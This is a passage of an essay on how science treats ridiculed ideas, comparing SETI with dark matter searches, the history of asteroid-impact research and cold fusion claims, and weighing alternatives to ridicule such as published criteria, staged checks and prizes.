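In an appendix, Wright and Oman-Reagan expand on their comparison of SETI with the search for dark matter particles. Physicists guess how an unknown particle might behave, for example by occasionally knocking an atomic nucleus in a detector, and look for that effect. SETI scientists similarly guess how aliens might communicate or use energy, and look for the results. The particle may never interact detectably with ordinary matter, and it may not exist at all if physicists are wrong about gravity. Physicists, like SETI scientists, could therefore search forever and find nothing.

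Besides having evidence that something is missing from our picture of galaxies, dark matter physicists can often calculate how many collisions a proposed particle would cause in a given detector. If the detector records too few, they can eliminate that particular theory. A search that finds no alien transmitters rarely eliminates a theory, because no theory predicts how many there should be.

In Undark's *The Pitfalls of Searching for Alien Life*, the physicist Richard Bower argues that a search for alien life is too binary, because a scientist who doesn't find any has nothing. Funders and universities prefer research that will teach them something even if scientists don't find what they are looking for.

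Wright replies in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* that a search that finds nothing still sets an upper limit. Suppose astronomers looking for waste heat from giant artificial structures rank the stars in a catalogue by how much unexplained heat they give off. Even before studying any star closely, they know that no structure around these stars produces more heat than the unexplained amount from the top-ranked star. If they then show that this heat comes from natural dust, the limit drops to the amount from the next star. They also learn about some very unusual stars.

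Early experimental limits can look silly. In 1955 the physicist Raymond Davis submitted a paper with a weak upper limit on neutrinos. A referee compared it to standing on a mountain, reaching for the Moon and concluding that the Moon was more than eight feet away. Davis later shared a Nobel Prize for detecting neutrinos from the Sun. The story is encouraging, but physicists had strong theoretical reasons to expect neutrinos, so Davis was refining a search for something that probably existed.

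A null result is more informative when the search covered more of the possibilities. Suppose an astronomer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain group of stars contains a transmitter. If she finds nothing in a search that had a 10 per cent chance of detecting it, her estimate should fall only to about 47 per cent. If the search had a 90 per cent chance, her estimate should fall to about 9 per cent. Bower's objection is therefore strong against a small search but weakens as searches become more thorough. Wright thinks that SETI has barely begun, so most of its null results so far are closer to the 10 per cent case. Later searches can build on these results if astronomers publish exactly what they ruled out, though Wright admits that for many years very few did.

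Wright also acknowledges a "funding paradox", in which scientists use a lack of results to justify asking for more money. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed planning every search so that it would produce something interesting even if it found no aliens. Dyson thought the Viking missions had set back exploration of Mars by 20 years because they came with a promise of a definite answer about life there and then found none. Wright agrees with Dyson up to a point, but doesn't want SETI to be worthwhile only as a by-product of other astronomy.

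Price's argument about high stakes supports research on catastrophes more strongly than it supports SETI. A civilization that has been transmitting for a million years will probably still be transmitting in 2060, so ignoring it now would only delay its discovery. A passing interstellar object is an exception, since astronomers have only months to study it. If we wrongly dismiss a warning of human extinction, we might not survive to correct the mistake.

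### How asteroids became respectable

People used to laugh at asteroid research too. The journalist Leon Jaroff recalled in Time that the scientists who began studying the danger in the 1970s had little money and "were greeted in Congress by giggles". Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, said in an interview quoted by The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013) that in the early 1990s people would laugh and ask when the last impact had been.

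People laughed at the asteroid danger even though there was a scientific case for it. Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, traces warnings back to 1941, when a Harvard astronomer wrote about the danger from an asteroid a few miles wide. By 1981 scientists had used Moon rocks to work out how often large objects strike, and had evidence that an impact killed the dinosaurs. Bernard Oliver, the engineer who later raised private money for SETI, was one of the people who proposed that NASA investigate the danger.

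Chapman estimated that an object more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 100,000 years. A major impact is very unlikely in any given year, but it would kill so many people that the average comes to hundreds of deaths a year worldwide, about the same as for some familiar natural hazards. In the summer of 1994, Sagan and Ostro wrote that an asteroid 1.5 kilometres across would probably kill more than a billion people. They thought a better assessment of the danger was well worth making because it would be so cheap.

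Congress accepted this kind of argument before anyone had watched a large impact. According to NASA, Congress first asked the agency to study the danger in 1991, under the leadership of George Brown, a congressman with a degree in physics. NASA's *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements* (2008) quotes the House science committee making the same argument as Price's slogan, about 30 years before Price did: the chances of a large impact were "extremely small" but the consequences "extremely large", so it was "only prudent" to assess the threat.

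Spectacular evidence came in July 1994, when fragments of a comet struck Jupiter over several days and left huge dark scars. Carolyn and Gene Shoemaker and David Levy had discovered the comet on course for the planet in 1993. The National Academies later wrote that the collision emphasized that impacts are "currently possible". The Planetary Report gives 1994 as the year Congress ordered a search to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects more than a kilometre wide within a decade, although a House subcommittee was still discussing that goal in 1998. In 2005 Congress ordered an expanded search, according to SpaceRef's *Hearing Charter*.

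Data didn't end the ridicule immediately. In 1998 Chapman still described funding as minimal and wrote that a former head of space science at NASA had deliberately played the subject down. Michalowski was complaining about the giggle factor in 2003. According to Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, NASA took on formal responsibility for defending the planet only in 2016, three years after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. Films may even have helped, since Chapman thought the two asteroid films of 1998 were forcing people to take the danger more seriously. Wright and Oman-Reagan, however, think bad films made SETI look ridiculous.

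Asteroid researchers had some advantages that SETI scientists lack. Nobody doubted that asteroids exist, and a search that finds no threat is good news, whereas finding no signal from a star makes nobody safer. In a statement published by the Southwest Research Institute, Chapman said that astronomers had charted only about 245 of some 2,000 asteroids big enough to threaten civilization, and that none of the 245 was heading for Earth. If they could show that 1,800 were safe, he said, the danger would be ten times smaller.

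Someone also has to collect the data while the idea is still being ridiculed. Asteroid hunters could do this with ordinary telescopes and a little money, so ridicule never hindered their research as much as it did cold fusion research. Researchers worried about AI were lucky that companies building powerful systems for commercial reasons produced much of the evidence for them. SETI scientists can't expect others to do the same, although astronomers studying something else might find an alien signal by accident.

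### Alternatives to ridicule

Szocik and Loeb want scientists to judge unusual proposals by published criteria, such as the quality of the data, whether the idea makes testable predictions and how much a study is likely to reveal. An investigator would have to name the best natural explanations for a strange object and say which observations could distinguish them from a technological one. Astronomers would stop giving the object priority once a natural explanation accounted for it or further study was unlikely to help. Szocik and Loeb concede that removing a taboo doesn't settle how to divide telescope time.

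Criteria won't remove prejudice, because a reviewer who finds aliens absurd can give a proposal to study them a low score for expected value. An enthusiast can give it a high one, and an object that most astronomers consider a comet was rated high on the scale named after Loeb. Still, other people can read a written score and challenge it, which is harder to do with ridicule.

Funders could also set aside money for high-risk, high-reward research. Wright recommends that SETI scientists keep some fraction of their effort for such work, and a national agency could do the same across all of science. To avoid wasting the money, it could pay in stages, as ARPA-E proposed for cold fusion. It would first fund only attempts to find one experiment that works on demand, and would support wider research only if somebody succeeded.

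Checking claims in stages makes it practical to examine less probable ones. Suppose a preliminary check takes a tenth of the effort of a full one and eliminates 90 per cent of false claims without losing any true ones. The average effort spent on a false claim then falls to a fifth of a full check, and a claim becomes worth checking at a probability of about 0.02 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Real preliminary checks will reject some true claims, but they are much more likely than ridicule to keep a true claim.

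Price prefers a prize for the first reliable repetition of Fleischmann and Pons's result. A sponsor would pay only for success, so false claims would cost it very little. The researchers would bear the cost of failure, which suits rich inventors better than young academics who need a salary.

Respected sponsors have the best record so far. Google's funding and reputation helped bring government laboratories back to cold fusion, and Price's centre at Cambridge tried to do the same for AI risk. But a sponsor's reputation can also mislead people. Price counted Darden's support as a point in Rossi's favour, and Darden's company ended up in court with Rossi. Google avoided this problem by paying independent scientists to test the claims and publish their results, even though they found no evidence of cold fusion.

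Price also wants scientists to stop using words such as "crank" and "crackpot", which insult people without saying what is wrong with their evidence. Some would object that such words warn the public quickly about bad science. He replies that police officers might also find their work easier if they could use violence, which doesn't make it a good idea. Scientists can still warn people if they give the reason. "Nobody has independently confirmed that this device works" would have been more useful to Rossi's investors than hearing that he was a crank.
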